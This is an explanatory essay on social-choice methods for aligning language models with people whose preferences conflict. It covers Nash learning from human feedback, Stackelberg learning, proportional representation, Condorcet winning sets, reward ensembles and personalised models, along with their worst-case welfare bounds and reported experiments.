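In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, a way to train a model towards such a lottery. It replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people prefer the first. Because a preference model doesn't score answers individually, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for a language model that no other model beats on average when their answers are compared. For one prompt with finitely many answers and no KL penalty, the result is a maximal lottery. If both models in the comparison have a KL penalty, the game between them has exactly one equilibrium.

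Nobody can list every possible answer, so developers approximate the equilibrium through *self-play*. The model generates answers, the preference model compares them with answers from the model's own current or earlier versions, and training makes the winners more likely. If each training step moves the model too far toward the latest winner, it never settles, as happened in the retraining loop with P, Q and R. With small enough steps, the average of all the versions approaches the lottery even if the individual versions keep circling it.

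*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested self-play on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by training it to name a favourite colour using 2,048 simulated comparisons. With the five people's preferences, the model trained with standard RLHF almost always said red, while the one trained with self-play almost always said blue, the majority's favourite. When the preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour. The question had only three possible answers, each one word long, which is about the easiest case for the method. With longer answers, the method depends on how well the preference model judges text that nobody has compared.

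### How much welfare each method can lose

Comparisons reveal little about how much people care, so a method that relies on them may miss the answer that would do people the most good. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss as *distortion*. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted model could give people by the average utility that the trained model gives them, and take the worst case. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility that the best permitted model could give them.

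In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with b times the gap in utility in place of the gap in scores. The number b, which they call β, measures how reliably choices follow utility. It is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty. When b is small, people often choose the answer they value less, and how often they do so shows how large the gap in utility is. When b is large, they almost always choose the answer they value more, whether the gap is large or moderate, so their choices show little about its size.

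The worst-case distortion of Nash learning is

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

which is close to b/2 when b is large. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less. For standard RLHF with no limit on how far the model can move, the distortion is at most the square of this expression, and for large b it is at least about b.

| b | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF with no KL limit |
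|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example with b = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the others, while the remaining 80% get 0.1 from every other answer and 0 from the special one. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. Yet people split almost evenly between any two answers, because however strongly the minority prefers the special answer, they can choose it at most 100% of the time. The data therefore give almost no sign of which answer is special.

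Under a KL limit, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with b, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same. Suppose b = 10 and almost everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. Because of that minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never gives C and the KL limit keeps it that way, training moves the model towards B, although A is worth 500 times as much on average. Nash learning avoids this mistake because the rival models face the same KL limit, so the contest is in effect between A and B, and A wins easily.

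The example depends on raters comparing answers that the model rarely gives. As noted earlier, RLHF does nearly as well as possible when the compared answers match the model's own. The whole analysis also puts everyone's utilities on one scale from 0 to 1, which is a debatable choice.

### Letting one player answer second

The lottery needs randomness because both players choose at the same time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) lets one player go first. The Leader gives an answer, then the Follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. The Leader's best choice is the answer that keeps the most votes against its strongest rival, so it doesn't need to randomise. In the population with camps of 45%, 30% and 25%, the Leader gives P, which keeps 45% of the votes against R. Q would keep only 30% against P, and R only 25% against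 Q.

The Follower is most useful when the same person can ask again. Suppose the three camps are equal and the Leader picks at random. Someone who draws repeatedly from the maximal lottery has a 56% chance of seeing their favourite within two answers and a 70% chance within three. If a Follower instead replaces each answer with the one that beats it, the chances are 67% and 100%, because three successive answers cover the whole cycle.

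Pásztor and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a preference model built from human ratings. The preference model favoured the Follower's answers over the original model's 80% of the time, over an RLHF model's 66% and over a Nash-trained model's 59%. On their own, the Leader's answers tied with the Nash-trained model's. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 9% to 35% for the Leader and 45% for the Follower. However, the Follower's accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 67% to 62%.

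AI models judged all the chat comparisons. The Follower also had a first attempt to improve on, so its advantage may have little to do with handling disagreement.

### Matching the shares of the population

If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, a model trained with RLHF or Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives that answer. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Letting a randomly drawn person choose each time would match those proportions exactly, but pairwise comparisons pooled from many people don't reveal how many rank each answer first. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody ranks B first. If the rankings are instead B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but half the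 population ranks B first.

Comparisons set an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first. Those people prefer it to every other answer, so their share cannot exceed the answer's support in the comparison where it does worst. Kim and colleagues make each answer's probability proportional to this limit. With camps of 45%, 30% and 25%, the method recovers the shares exactly.

| | Share ranking it first | Maximal lottery | Stackelberg Leader | Proportional method |
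|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45% | 50% | 100% | 45% |
| Q | 30% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| R | 25% | 40% | 0% | 25% |

With M options, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee every option more than 2/M of its proportional share. Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head. In the colour example, blue is the Condorcet winner, but the method chooses blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts probability towards the options with the highest limits.

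In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. But it gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while the other two methods never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional method was also harder to manipulate. By misreporting its preferences, a group with the same favourite film could raise that film's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 under a version of the proportional method.

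The results were weaker with the language model Qwen2.5-3B and ten colours. The most under-represented colour got only 9% of its proportional share, though direct preference optimisation gave it almost nothing.

### A small set of models

If a developer offers one model at Ana's ideal point and another at Ben's, no third model can win a majority. Ana and Ben already have their ideal models, so only Chloe could prefer a third. The pair is a *Condorcet winning set*, which means that at most half of the people prefer any given outside option to everything in the set.

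Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011. They found elections that need three options and conjectured that three are always enough. According to *Winning in the Limit* (2026), later work on a related problem implied that 32 are always enough. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) reduced the number to six, and Song, Nguyen and Lin reduced it to five in *A few good choices* (2025). These results hold for any number of people, any number of options and any rankings, so they don't require a behaviour space.

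Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short version of the proof:

1. Pick a threshold t between 0 and 1. There is a lottery over the options such that, for any challenger, at most a share 1 − t of the people rank the challenger *high*, meaning that they prefer it to the lottery's draw with a probability above t.
2. Draw k options from this lottery. For any one person, each draw has a chance of at least 1 − t of being so good that they rank everything better than it high. All k draws fail to do this with a probability of at most t^k, so some set of k options fails at most a share t^k of the people.
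3. Anyone who prefers the challenger to the whole set either ranks the challenger high or is among those the set fails. Together they make up at most 1 − t + t^k of the population.

With five options and t = 0.67, the limit is 46.5%, which is less than half. With four options, the lowest limit this argument gives is 52.8%.

In August 2026, de Azevedo and Hennebelle proved in *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* that four options are enough when people have Euclidean preferences in a plane. They also showed that up to two-thirds of people may prefer a challenger to the best single option in a plane, as in the earlier case of three equal camps. It remained unknown whether three options are always enough.

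So a developer would need only a handful of models to prevent any new model from winning a majority. But Chloe is still 6 units from the nearest model. Models for Ana and Chloe, or for Ben and Chloe, would be just as stable, so somebody has to decide which of the three goes without a model.

### Reward ensembles and personal models

A developer can also use several reward models instead of one. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small *reward ensemble*, a weighted set of reward models whose rankings split in the same proportions as people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight score it higher. Three equally weighted reward models, each ranking P, Q and R as one of Ana, Ben and Chloe does, would reproduce every two-to-one split in the cycle, which no single set of scores can do. The method doesn't require data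 on which group anyone belongs to. But different ensembles can fit the same splits, as the two populations with even splits show, so the models in an ensemble may not correspond to real groups.

A developer can use each reward model to train a separate language model. The developer can then show users answers from several models, combine the answers into a consensus statement, choose the model that best fits a user's stated preferences, or pick a model at random.

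Fitting a separate model to each user would take more comparisons than most people provide. Personalised methods therefore assume that everyone's preferences are mixtures of the same few components, and estimate each user's mixture from a small number of choices. This can work because each comparison reveals which side of a line in the behaviour space a person's ideal point lies on. If the space has only a few dimensions, a few well-chosen comparisons narrow down where that point is.

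A developer can also serve groups, which is a middle option between one lottery for everybody and one model per user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for overlapping groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. It learns a lottery for each group, using one comparison per person in training, and gives each person a blend of their groups' lotteries. For every group at once, it matches the worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives for the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

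The researchers tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing a coffee completely at random scored 1.12, so Nash learning, which learns one lottery for everybody, served that group less well than random choice. The researchers picked the groups after examining a reserved sample of the ratings, which may have favoured their method.

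### When randomness is unacceptable

Someone who asks the same medical question twice should not get conflicting advice. Pásztor and colleagues similarly object that the randomness in Nash learning can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. Randomness also gives people a reason to repeat a request that was refused. If 5% of raters want a model to help with a dangerous request and the model therefore helps 5% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting help.

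A developer could draw an option at random once and keep it for, say, a year. This makes the model consistent and still gives every option a fair chance before the draw. But if the draw produces P, two of the three people will prefer R all year. The developer could instead randomise only among acceptable answers, for example in tone or creative writing, where variety is an advantage, but would then need another rule to decide which answers are acceptable.

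The dependence on the list of options is easier to reduce. In Nash learning, the options include every model within the KL limit, so nobody has to draw up a shortlist such as P, Q and R. The starting model and the limit still determine which models are included, and the preference model has to estimate how people would judge answers they have never seen.

### Choices that affect other people

The argument for offering several models assumes that people care only about the model they use. Ben may want models to refuse risky requests because he fears what other people could do with a permissive model. Giving him a cautious model and Ana a permissive one would not reduce that risk.

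One reply is to personalise only what affects the user alone, which can simplify the shared problem even if it can't solve it. If bluntness is a private matter, Ana, Ben and Chloe can each have the tone they like and vote only on refusal. The median is then stable because only one dimension is left, though Ben will dislike it.

This works only if the shared questions come down to a single dimension. If people must also agree on, say, how far models should protect the privacy of third parties, majority votes can cycle again. People can also dispute which effects are private and which are shared, and whoever decides which axes are private also decides which disagreements the group still has to settle. Halpern and colleagues warn that fitting a model to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, which has led some researchers to call for limits on personalisation.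 Even a model's tone may affect others if it changes how people argue in public.
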